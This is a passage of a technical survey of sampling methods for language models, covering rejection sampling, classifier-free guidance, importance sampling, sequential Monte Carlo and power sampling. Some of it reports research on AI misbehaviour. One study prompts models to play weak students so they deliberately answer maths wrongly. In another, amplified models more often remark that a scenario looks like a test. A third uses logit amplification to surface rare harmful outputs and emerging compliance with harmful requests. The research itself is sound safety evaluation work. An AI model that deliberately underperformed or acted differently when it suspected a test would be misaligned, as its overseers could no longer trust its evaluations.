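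GPT-4o's written probabilities were almost perfect in Jang and colleagues' tests, while those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier were badly wrong. The two tests differed in both the model and the difficulty of the targets. GPT-4o only had to copy a few round numbers from the prompt, and it did worse on survey answers that the prompt didn't contain. The small model faced harder targets and often couldn't turn even a stated probability into the right numbers. We can't infer from either result how accurate a model's probabilities will be for five jokes it has just made up, where there is usually no correct distribution to compare them with.

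Correcting a sample towards a target distribution requires the probability with which the model actually produced that sample (see "Sampling with explicit weights"), and the estimate the model writes in its answer can't replace it.

For the same reason, it isn't clear that drawing in proportion to the written probabilities is better than drawing evenly. Zhang and colleagues used tuned models to simulate people whom a persuader asks to donate to charity, and compared the simulated donations with those of real participants. A plain prompt scored 0.39 on a measure where zero is a perfect match. Drawing from five candidates per turn according to their written probabilities scored 0.25, and drawing evenly from as many candidates as the model chose to write scored 0.20. The last two methods also differed in the number of candidates, so the comparison doesn't show that weighting made the match worse.

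### Letting the model accept or reject a draw

If the target distribution is known, the model can judge proposed samples instead of producing its own. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, call this verbalized rejection sampling. It uses a more general form of rejection sampling than the one that keeps every output meeting a condition. A program draws x from an easy distribution Q, and the sampler accepts it with probability

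P(x) / (M · Q(x))

where P is the target and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x).

Suppose the target is a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, and Q is a fair coin. Then M is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The sampler should accept every 0, and accept a 1 with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 43%. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts about 50 zeros and 21 ones, which matches the target's 7 to 3 ratio. Each accepted sample takes 1.4 proposals on average.

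In the verbalized version, the prompt describes P and Q in words and gives the proposed value. The model writes out its reasoning and answers T to accept or F to reject. After a rejection, the program proposes a new value and sends a new request.

Xiao and colleagues tested four tuned models on 101 coins, whose probability of landing on 1 ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and collected 100 samples for each coin. The new method had lower error than direct requests for all four models, in most cases by more than half. The table gives the average total variation distance for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, calculated by dividing the published score by 101. Even a perfect sampler would average about 0.03, because 100 flips rarely match a coin's probabilities exactly.

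| Method | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Direct request for a flip | 0.20 |
| Accept or reject, with random proposals | 0.06 |
| The same, with an instruction to use M correctly | 0.07 |
| Accept or reject, always proposing 1 | 0.12 |
| The same, with an instruction to use M correctly | 0.18 |

Improving the wording alone was less effective. A direct request that stated only the probability of a 1 had an average TV of 0.25. One version that stated both probabilities averaged 0.12, but the best wording differed between models. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either.

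The improvement is surprising because the model still has to make a random decision, accepting a 1 about 43% of the time in the example. To test whether the prompt was responsible, the researchers removed the outside randomness by always proposing 1, and adjusted the coin in the prompt so that the correct acceptance rate equalled the probability they wanted. This lowered the average TV from 0.20 to 0.12. In their written reasoning, the models often left M out of the calculation. When the researchers told the models to include it, most of the gain disappeared, so the prompt seems to have helped partly by causing a mistake. With random proposals, the same instruction made little difference.

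Most of the gain therefore comes from the algorithm, which reduces the effect of the model's errors. In the example, the models reliably accept every 0, as they should, so their errors affect only the 1s. If a model accepts 63% of the 1s instead of 43%, the final share of 1s is 39% instead of 30%. If it accepts only 23%, the share is 19%. An error of 20 percentage points in the acceptance rate thus changes the final share by 9 to 11 points, whereas a direct request with the same error would give 50% or 10%. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for this coin, the method is better than a direct request with an equal error if that error is below about 43 points.

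A fully collapsed model would still fail. If it accepts every 1, the result is a fair coin, and if it rejects every 1, the result is always 0. The method also needs a program to flip a fair coin, and that program could easily produce the 30% coin itself. The method would be more useful for a target that someone can describe in words but can't write as code. Apart from coins, the researchers tested only binomial distributions, which count the successes in a series of flips and are just as easy to program.

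### Deriving the choice from a random string

In String Seed of Thought, Misaki and Akiba have a model write a random string and compute its answer from it, without an outside program. The prompt gives the target distribution and lets the model choose how to use the string. Suppose the target is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the model writes "k7Q". The standard numeric codes of these characters are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders from 0 to 6 mean A and those from 7 to 9 mean B, the answer is A.

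Misaki and Akiba found that DeepSeek-R1 mostly used this kind of sum in its reasoning for even targets. For uneven ones it often chose a rolling hash, which multiplies each code by a power of a fixed number before adding, so the order of the characters also affects the result. The table shows results for an uneven target with nine options, one with a probability of 36% and the others with 8% each. Results are given as Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is zero for identical distributions. All the models are tuned, and the last three are reasoning models.

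| Model | Plain request | With a random string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.290 | 0.034 |
| o4-mini | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.138 | 0.018 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.261 | 0.011 |

An ordinary random number generator scored 0.014 with the same number of draws, so the two best models were about as accurate as the test could detect. Adding a new random string to each prompt also helped DeepSeek-R1, but on uneven targets the model did better with strings it wrote itself. Misaki and Akiba suggest that a model writes strings of a length and type it can easily work with.

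A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model chose more evenly among the whole numbers from 0 to 127 when made to reason for longer. Its strings also became more complex, even at temperature zero. In the string experiment, the model wrote 100 strings one after another, so each could differ from those before it. Separate requests with the same prompt at temperature zero would normally all produce the same string, so the method still needs some randomness from the sampler.

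In rock-paper-scissors, the string made a model much harder to exploit. Misaki and Akiba played the model in 100-game matches against ten strong programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves. With the string, its average score stayed near zero, the result expected from random play. With a plain instruction to choose at random, it lost more often than it won.

For open-ended requests, DeepSeek-R1 usually listed possible answers and used the string to pick one, all in a single response. For creative requests, it more often wrote a template and used different parts of the string to fill in the details. On a set of real user requests, the average number of distinct answers among eight rose from 3.4 to 5.3, and a score that also counts quality rose from 4.1 to 4.9. On the open-ended requests from the previous section, raising the temperature to 1 did slightly better than the string on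 this combined score, 6.0 against 5.9.

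## Turning a prompt's effect up or down during decoding

A tuned model often moves only part of the way towards a role that its prompt describes. Someone who can read the model's logits can strengthen the effect without rewriting the prompt. They run the model with and without the prompt, then exaggerate the difference between the two sets of logits at each token before sampling. The possible gain depends on how far the prompt moves the model on its own.

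### How far a system prompt moves a model

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's behaviour profile as the joint distribution of its scores on a set of traits, such as agreeableness, over many test questions. A model is steerable to the extent that prompts can shift this profile from what it is without them. A joint profile could show whether a prompt for agreeableness also makes a model less conscientious. But each statement in the data is labelled for only one trait, so the researchers measured 32 traits one at a time.

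The researchers put their prompts in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Each prompt tells the model to abide by certain principles and lists k statements that fit a given trait, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." The model then answers yes or no when asked whether it would say various other statements. They increase the steering effort by raising k.

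Each trait has two indices, one for steering towards it and one for steering away. An index is roughly how far the model's score moves in the requested direction, as a share of the full range from never to always fitting the trait. Suppose a model fits a trait 80% of the time without a prompt, 95% with a prompt for the trait and 30% with a prompt against it. The indices are then about 0.15 and 0.50. Because the baseline is 80%, the first index could never exceed 0.20, so a low index may reflect a skewed baseline rather than resistance to the prompt.

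The six small tuned models in the study had skewed baselines on many traits, and they were generally easier to steer away from a trait than towards it. With one statement in the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.22 when steered towards the traits and 0.56 when steered away from them, while granite-7b-lab averaged 0.05 and 0.16. Adding more statements usually made steering more effective.

Adding the two indices cancels out the starting point, so a perfectly steerable model would score 1. On this sum, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.78 and granite-7b-lab 0.21. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on five newer tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These models scored 0.60 to 0.83 with one statement and 0.85 to 0.93 with five. On yes-or-no questions, a short list of statements can therefore move such models across most of the range.

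Larger models also take on some roles readily. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a system prompt for a sarcastic persona made DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models express much more negative emotion in the first 33 turns of a conversation, and one for a cold persona made them less empathetic. But Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 resisted some explicit instructions to suppress a behaviour, while four other frontier models never did.

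A mild baseline preference can also hide a strong asymmetry in how a model responds to prompts. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measures steerability as a change in log odds and illustrates it with an invented model that favours the young over the old 60% to 40%. A prompt favouring the young moves the split to 80/20, a change of 0.98, while a prompt favouring the old moves it only to 55/45, a change of 0.20.

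### Exaggerating the difference a prompt makes

Let p(x) be the probability of an output without the prompt s, and p(x | s) its probability with the prompt. The exaggerated distribution is

p_γ(x) = p(x) · (p(x | s) / p(x))^γ / Z

The ratio in brackets is the factor by which the prompt changes the probability of x. The prompt has no effect at γ = 0 and its ordinary effect at γ = 1. Values between 0 and 1 weaken that effect, and values above 1 strengthen it. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to p(s | x), which measures how strongly the output suggests the prompt, so γ = 2 counts the same evidence twice. The formula is also an exponential tilt of p, with the logarithm of the ratio as the reward and β = 1/γ.

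Suppose a model greets users with one of three words, and a prompt asks it to talk like a pirate. The last row of the table shows the total variation (TV) distance to the conditioned target, which gives "Ahoy" a probability of 0.80 and "Arr" 0.20.

| | No prompt (γ = 0) | γ = 0.5 | Ordinary prompt (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Ahoy | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
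| Arr | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Odds of Arr to Ahoy | 1:4 | 1:2.8 | 1:2 | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| TV to the conditioned target | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

At γ = 2, "Hello" has a weight of 0.70²/0.90, or about 0.54, and the other two words have weights of 0.50 each. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities in the table. "Arr" gains most because the prompt multiplied its probability by 5, compared with 2.5 for "Ahoy". Each increase of 1 in γ therefore doubles the odds of "Arr" to "Ahoy".

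Exaggerating the prompt's effect makes pirate greetings more common but moves their relative odds away from the original 4:1. At γ = 3, 90% of greetings are pirate greetings, but the distribution is slightly farther from the conditioned target than at γ = 2. The formula amplifies the prompt's errors along with its intended effect. In the four-output example from the first section, the prompt moved the odds of C to D from 4:1 to 1:1, and γ = 2 would move them to 1:4.

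Large values of γ can also make text incoherent. A fourth token might make no sense as a greeting, yet the pirate prompt might happen to raise its probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand. It would hardly ever appear in ordinary sampling, but because its ratio is 100, its probability would be about 0.6% at γ = 2, 19% at γ = 3 and 86% at γ = 4. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore adds a plausibility threshold, so that the method doesn't boost tokens that are very unlikely under the ordinary prompt. This breaks the link with Bayes' rule but works well in practice. It also excludes any useful token below the threshold.

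### Classifier-free guidance for text

The formula comes from image generation, where developers first used a separate classifier to push pictures towards a description. Classifier-free guidance instead compares the generator's own predictions with and without the description. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. Language models need no extra training for this because they can already continue a text with or without the prompt.

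They first tested base models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families on nine benchmarks, at γ = 1.5. Most scores rose. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, LLaMA-7B's score rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. Guidance requires two passes through the model for each token, so the researchers compared guided models with unguided ones twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of the nine benchmarks. The guided models did better on two, and the larger models did better on the other two.

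Guidance also made a tuned chatbot, GPT4All, follow its system prompt more closely. The researchers compared each new system prompt, such as one asking for a sad response, with the chatbot's default system prompt instead of with no prompt, so guidance exaggerated only what was new in the request. In a blind comparison, people judged the guided answer to follow the system prompt better 75% of the time at γ = 3, the best setting. Relevance to the user's question didn't suffer until γ reached 4.

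The effect on diversity is visible in code generation. The table shows the share of 164 problems that CodeGen-350M, a model trained to continue Python programs, solved at a temperature of 0.2 with one, ten or a hundred attempts at each.

| γ | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
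| 2.0 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

Slight guidance helped a user who took the first answer but hurt one who sampled a hundred answers and kept any that worked. Many problems that the model occasionally solved without guidance went unsolved with it. Someone searching for something unusual needs these rare successes, so exaggerating a prompt's effect can remove the outputs that a later filter is meant to keep.

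In the base Falcon-7B, guidance at γ = 1.5 reduced the average entropy of the next token from 5.4 to 4.7, about the same as in the instruction-tuned version. But the guided and tuned models mostly favoured different tokens. Guidance also reordered the likely tokens to some extent, which lowering the temperature can't do.

### System prompt strength

Dong and colleagues use the same arithmetic to help tuned models depart from their usual helpful manner. They compare the developer's system prompt with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant" and exaggerate the difference by an amount they call "system prompt strength". Their α equals γ − 1, so an α of 1 corresponds to γ = 2 here. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

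| Test | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: formatting and length instructions followed | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
| OffTopicEval: off-topic questions refused | 17.9% | 60.6% | 80.7% |
| OffTopicEval: on-topic questions accepted | 98.9% | 72.5% | 43.9% |
| Prompt-Steering: sum of the two indices, one statement | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Maths score in the role of a weak student | 43.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
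| Maths score in the role of a strong student | 83.5% | 75.5% | 65.5% |

Llama had the largest gain on IFEval, at 8.5 points. The four other models gained 1.1 to 2.5 points at γ = 2 and did worse at γ = 3 than with no exaggeration. The method also made scores less sensitive to prompt wording. Across five versions of the IFEval prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B's score ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without exaggeration and from 65.0% to 68.6% at γ = 2.

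OffTopicEval gives a model a narrow job, such as medical assistant, and tests whether it refuses questions outside that job. Much of Llama's improvement came from refusing more questions of all kinds, including those within its job. Dong and colleagues avoided this by replacing the default prompt with one that described the unwanted behaviour, an overly helpful assistant that answers any question. At γ = 4, Llama then refused 62.8% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96.2% of legitimate ones, which is the source of the 45-point gain they report. However, when the off-topic questions were disguised, Llama refused only 4.8% of them, compared with 30.4% when the default prompt was used at γ = 3. With the same pair of prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B accepted more legitimate questions but refused fewer off-topic ones than it had without exaggeration.

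With one statement in the prompt, the method raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on Prompt-Steering, Miehling and colleagues' benchmark, from 0.60 to 0.73 at γ = 3. Listing five statements without exaggeration gave 0.85. The longer prompt also did better than exaggeration on the other four models, and it didn't double the computation.

Exaggerating the prompt's effect helped more when the role conflicted with the model's training. Told to answer as a weak student, Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of school maths problems. At γ = 2 it solved 31.5%, and at γ = 3 it solved 11%. Tuned models rarely give deliberately wrong answers, and the method made them common. But the formula doesn't determine how weak the student should be. Someone who wanted a student who scored 50% would have to find the right γ by trial and error, and the mistakes might still not resemble a real student's.

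All of these tests used temperature zero, so they cover only the model's most likely answer. The method also needs the complete logits under both prompts, so Dong and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that few systems that run large language models use classifier-free guidance.

### Token by token or whole texts

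The formula works for either a single token or a whole text, but the results differ. Programs apply it to each token in turn because nobody can add up the weights of every possible text.

Suppose a user wants a story with a sad ending. The model opens with "Once" half the time and "Late" the other half, with or without the prompt. Stories that open with "Once" always end happily. Those that open with "Late" end sadly 10% of the time without the prompt and 50% with it. The ordinary prompt therefore produces a sad ending 25% of the time.

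With γ = 2 at each token, the opening stays at 50/50, because the prompt made no difference there. After "Late", the weight of a sad ending is 0.5²/0.1, or 2.5, and that of a happy one is 0.5²/0.9, or 0.28. A sad ending then has a probability of 90%, so 45% of all stories end sadly. Applied to whole stories, the formula gives these weights:

- "Once" with a happy ending: 0.50²/0.50 = 0.50
- "Late" with a happy ending: 0.25²/0.45 = 0.14
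- "Late" with a sad ending: 0.25²/0.05 = 1.25

Sad stories now make up 66% of the total. The whole-text version gives more weight to "Late" because that opening leads to endings the prompt makes more likely. The token version selects the opening before accounting for the endings, then rescales the probabilities after each opening to add up to one. This rescaling discards the difference in total weight between the openings, which is large.

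*Cola2* (2026) also notes, in its derivation of guidance, that reweighting tokens doesn't guarantee the corresponding distribution over complete outputs. The same is true of temperature. The first section described temperature as raising each output's probability to a power, which is exact for a single token but not for a longer text sampled one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two differ, and *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling at every token instead of once. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives a probability of 0.213 to answers that begin with a certain token, while a temperature of one half gives them 0.308. Squaring whole answers makes that first token less likely because its continuations are uncertain.

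*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports that the two ways of rescaling also differ significantly in real models, when a model's distributions under two prompts are combined. Correcting whole texts towards the exact target requires weighting the samples (see "Sampling with explicit weights").

### The same arithmetic between two models

The two sets of logits can also come from two versions of a model, such as one before and one after further training. Exaggerating the difference then shows what the training would have done if it had gone further in the same direction. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) used this to try different tuning strengths without retraining. If the tuned model is an exponential tilt of the original with strength β, then γ turns it into a tilt with strength β/γ, but only approximately, again because it is applied token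 by token. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed.

*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 report from the interpretability company Goodfire, used the method to find rare harmful outputs. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then gave it an unrelated prompt from someone fed up with their husband. The trained model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 responses. Setting γ to 1.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30, and the harmful answers remained coherent.

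A small exaggeration of a prompt's effect can make a large difference because it applies at every token. If it raises the probability of each token the text needs by a third over 20 steps, the whole text becomes more than 300 times as likely.

In a second case, Goodfire studied the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. After 5% of that stage, the model still refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 samples. At γ = 21, it complied in one of every 25 samples. By the end of the stage, the model complied in one of every 100 samples without amplifying the logit differences, so the method had revealed the change early. γ had to be this high because 5% of the stage had barely changed the logits, so values of γ aren't comparable between pairs of models.

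Anthropic applied the method to a much larger tuned model, exaggerating the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's answers then stated more often, and sometimes earlier, that a scenario looked like a test. The answers also became blunter, which Anthropic attributes to training against flattery.

The method can't bring out every rare behaviour. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that a token may be so unlikely that the strength needed to sample it makes the text incoherent. They instead run both models on fixed, ordinary text and list the tokens whose logits the training raised most often. This can reveal what a model learned without making it show the behaviour.

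Goodfire warns that the amplified rate overestimates how common a behaviour is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate the true rate from the amplified one. Their main example is the tuned model Qwen3-8B, which they trained further to avoid a security flaw in code. They amplify the difference between the two versions, moving away from the safer one, until the flaw is common. They choose the amplification strength, γ, from unlabelled samples, then check about a thousand outputs for the flaw. They use the token probabilities of the flawed outputs to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with γ, which lets them extrapolate from a single strength.

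In one batch, 124 of 1,024 outputs had the flaw at 4.5 steps beyond the starting model, where one step is the difference between the two versions. If each step back divided the rate by seven, the starting model would produce the flaw about once in 50,000 outputs. This assumes that the logarithm of the rate changes linearly with the number of steps, which the formula doesn't guarantee. Still, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for rates as low as about one in 100,000.

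## Sampling with explicit weights

A program can correct a prompt's errors after the model has written its outputs, provided it can compute how far the prompt over- or under-produced each one. In the four-output example, the prompt gave C and D a probability of 0.35 each, although the original model writes C four times as often as D. Importance sampling corrects this by giving every wanted output a weight:

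w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here p is the original model and q, the proposal distribution, is the prompted model. C gets a weight of 0.08/0.35, about 0.23, and D gets 0.02/0.35, about 0.057. A and B get zero because they fail the condition. In 100 typical draws from q, the 35 C's have a total weight of 8 and the 35 D's a total weight of 2, which restores the original 4:1 odds. For an exponential tilt, the weight is p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / q(x), and every output keeps some weight.

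With the prompt, 70 of every 100 draws are usable instead of 10. Those 70 are worth somewhat less than 70 equally weighted draws, because each C counts four times as much as each D. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 51, about five times the 10 from unprompted draws. The prompted distribution is therefore a good proposal, even though it approximates the conditioned target poorly, with a total variation distance of 0.45.

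Someone who needs a single text can pick one of the draws at random, in proportion to the weights. With few draws, the result follows the target only approximately. If only one draw is usable, for example, it is always picked, whatever its weight. Rejection sampling is exact if the largest possible weight is known. In the example, it keeps every C and a quarter of the D's, so each accepted output takes 2.3 prompted draws instead of 10 unprompted ones.

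### What the weights require

The program needs the probability of each text under both prompts. It gets p(x) by running the finished text through the model after the original prompt, which takes one extra pass. This is impossible on a chat service that hides token probabilities. With reasoning models, the probability of an answer is harder to compute because it is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to that answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting the reasoning and the answer together as one text.

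The proposal also has to produce every wanted output often enough for it to appear in the sample. Suppose a different prompt gave D a probability of 0.69 and C only 0.001. C's weight would be 80, so the method would still be correct in principle, but 100 draws would contain no C about 90% of the time. The user would see only D's, all with the same weight, and could not detect the error from the sample. One remedy is to take a tenth of the draws from the unprompted model and compute the weights from the resulting mixture, so that no weight p(x)/q(x) can exceed 10.

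Long texts make weights uneven even when coverage is good, because a text's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose each token multiplies the weight by 1.25 with probability 4/9 and by 0.8 with probability 5/9, which are small corrections that average 1. A thousand 20-token texts are then equivalent to about 377 equally weighted ones, and a thousand 100-token texts to about eight. At 200 tokens, a single text often has at least a quarter of the total weight.

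The number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the proposal, a result that *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) takes from earlier statistical work. In the four-output example, the prompt reduces this divergence from 2.30 nats to 0.55, so e raised to the divergence falls from 10 to 1.7. If a prompt left a divergence of 20 nats on a longer task, this factor would be nearly 500 million.

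### Correcting partial texts

Importance sampling finds out which texts were worth writing only after the model has finished them. Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during the writing. It keeps many partial texts at once and repeats these steps:

1. The program extends every partial text by one token drawn from the proposal.
2. It multiplies each text's weight by p(token)/q(token), and by the ratio of the text's new look-ahead value to its old one. The look-ahead value is an estimate of how well the text will turn out.
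3. If the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold, such as half the number of texts, it resamples. It draws a new set of the same size from the current texts, in proportion to their weights, and then makes all weights equal. Texts with high weights tend to appear several times in the new set, and those with low weights tend to disappear.
4. Once the texts are complete, it replaces the look-ahead value with the real condition or reward and picks a text in proportion to the final weights.

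In the previous section's story example, the model opens with "Once" or "Late" equally often. Only stories that open with "Late" can end sadly, and 10% of them do, so about five of 100 unprompted stories end sadly. A perfect look-ahead function would give "Once" a value of 0 and "Late" a value of 0.1, so resampling after the first word would leave 100 copies of "Late". About ten of the finished stories would end sadly. If the model instead continued from "Late" with the prompt that makes half of those stories end sadly, about 50 would.

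An inaccurate look-ahead function wastes samples but doesn't change the target distribution. Suppose a text's look-ahead values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the finished text meets the condition, which counts as 1. When the ratios 0.4/0.1, 0.2/0.4 and 1/0.2 are multiplied, the middle values cancel, leaving 1/0.1, or 10. The samples are guaranteed to approach the target as the number of texts grows. With a limited number, resampling may permanently delete a text that would have turned out well, and it fills the set with copies. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes a standard remedy, which is to follow resampling with random changes to the texts that leave the target distribution unchanged.

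### Learning to look ahead

The best look-ahead value for a condition is the probability that the finished text will meet it. Computing this exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to estimate it in their work on twisted sequential Monte Carlo. The training raises the network's values for the openings of texts that fit the target and lowers them for openings whose values are currently too high. Multiplying the model's next-token probabilities by these values before each draw can also improve the proposal. In the story example, the model would then produce "Late" immediately.

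Their hardest test on rare outputs used a small base model trained on simple stories. The target was stories to which a classifier assigned a more than 99% probability of being toxic, and finding one by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Importance sampling from the plain model generally found none in up to about 2,000 samples. With the plain model still as the proposal, resampling with the learned look-ahead values eventually gave nearly exact samples. Building those values into the proposal achieved this with far fewer samples, and resampling then made little difference.

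Zhao and colleagues could say "nearly exact" because they also derived bounds on the distance from the target. The bounds depend on Z, the total weight of the target before rescaling. In the four-output example, Z is 0.10, the original probability of C or D, and the average weight over all 100 draws, counting zero for A and B, is also 0.10. Sequential Monte Carlo estimates Z in a similar way. The estimate is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, which gives a lower bound on log Z. For an upper bound, the program includes one exact sample from the target among the partial texts and never deletes it.

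The gap between the two bounds limits the error. If they are −12.3 and −12.1, the KL divergences between the sampler and the target, summed over both directions, are at most 0.2 nats. Each bound is an average, so estimating it takes repeated runs. Rejection sampling can provide the exact sample with one success, so even a condition that takes a great deal of computation to meet has to be met only once.

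The method can also measure samplers that don't use weights, as long as their probabilities are computable. With the base model GPT-2 Medium and a target of one-star reviews, single draws from the learned proposal had a divergence of 0.55 nats to the target and 0.47 nats in the other direction. When the small story model from the toxicity test had to fill in the 15 tokens before a given ending, the divergences were 23.9 and 8.9 nats. A prompted model's probabilities are computable too, so the method could also bound how far a prompted model is from its target.

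Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the look-ahead needs or to relax the requirements on it. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that people can design the look-ahead by hand, for example by rewarding partial sentences that already contain words typical of the wanted grammatical construction. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves an accuracy guarantee that requires a limit only on an average measure of the look-ahead's error, whereas the comparable earlier theory required the look-ahead to be accurate in the worst case. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that the plain model is the easiest proposal to sample from but can require many more partial texts than a proposal designed for the target.

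### Power sampling

Some target distributions can be defined without a reward or condition. Power sampling aims to sample from p(x)^α, normalized over whole texts, usually with α = 4. Karan and Du proposed it in *Reasoning with Sampling* to improve a model's reasoning without training or a special prompt.

Suppose a model solves a problem in one way with probability 0.40, and in three other ways, which share an opening, with probability 0.20 each. Power sampling with α = 4 raises the probability of the most likely solution to 0.84. A per-token temperature of 1/4 lowers it to 0.16, because the shared opening has a probability of 0.60 at the first token. Power sampling therefore helps if the correct solution is the most likely individual text, even when most samples are wrong.

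Power sampling with an exponent above one makes unlikely outputs even rarer, as the raters' preference for typical answers does, so it isn't a general way to get rare outputs. It can help only when a rare kind of output includes some texts that are individually likely.

Karan and Du sample with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program picks a random position in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the two versions by p(x)^α, corrected for how likely the model is to propose each one. If the new version scores higher, the program always accepts it. Otherwise, the lower the new version scores, the less likely the program is to accept it. The program makes ten such attempts for every 192 tokens it adds. The table compares the results with reinforcement learning (RL) on maths problems. Phi-3.5-mini is instruction-tuned, and the other two are base models.

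| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Maths | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Coding | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Coding | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Coding | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

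On maths, power sampling came within four points of RL on both base models. With many attempts per problem it did better than RL, because its solutions were more varied. But a low temperature alone accounts for 60% to 80% of the improvement on maths. The coding comparison favours power sampling, because the RL used no coding problems. Some of the baseline scores may also be too low, since *Power-SMC* measured 64.0% for ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B on the same coding test.

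Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* measured its running time at 28 times that of ordinary sampling for Qwen2.5-7B on maths, and reduced this to 1.6 times, with similar accuracy, by using sequential Monte Carlo instead. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that the original algorithm wastes much of its computation rewriting from positions where the next token is almost certain, and they rewrite from positions near uncertain tokens instead.

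### Whether power sampling matches RL

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with other base models and harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They drew the ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.6, so the baseline already had part of the benefit of a low temperature.

| Base model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL |
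|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On the 2024 AIME problems, power sampling lowered both Qwen models' scores. It also made AIME answers more likely to end in repetition (13.1%, up from 6.7%) or without a final answer (22.4%, up from 12.2%). Repetitive text is very predictable, so a method that favours likely texts tends to favour it.

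Changing the first word of the answer did more. The RL-trained Qwen3-4B consistently opened with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from RL. Replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens with the RL model's choices recovered 90% of the gain. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce some of these replacements, so a short cue can't supply everything that RL changed.

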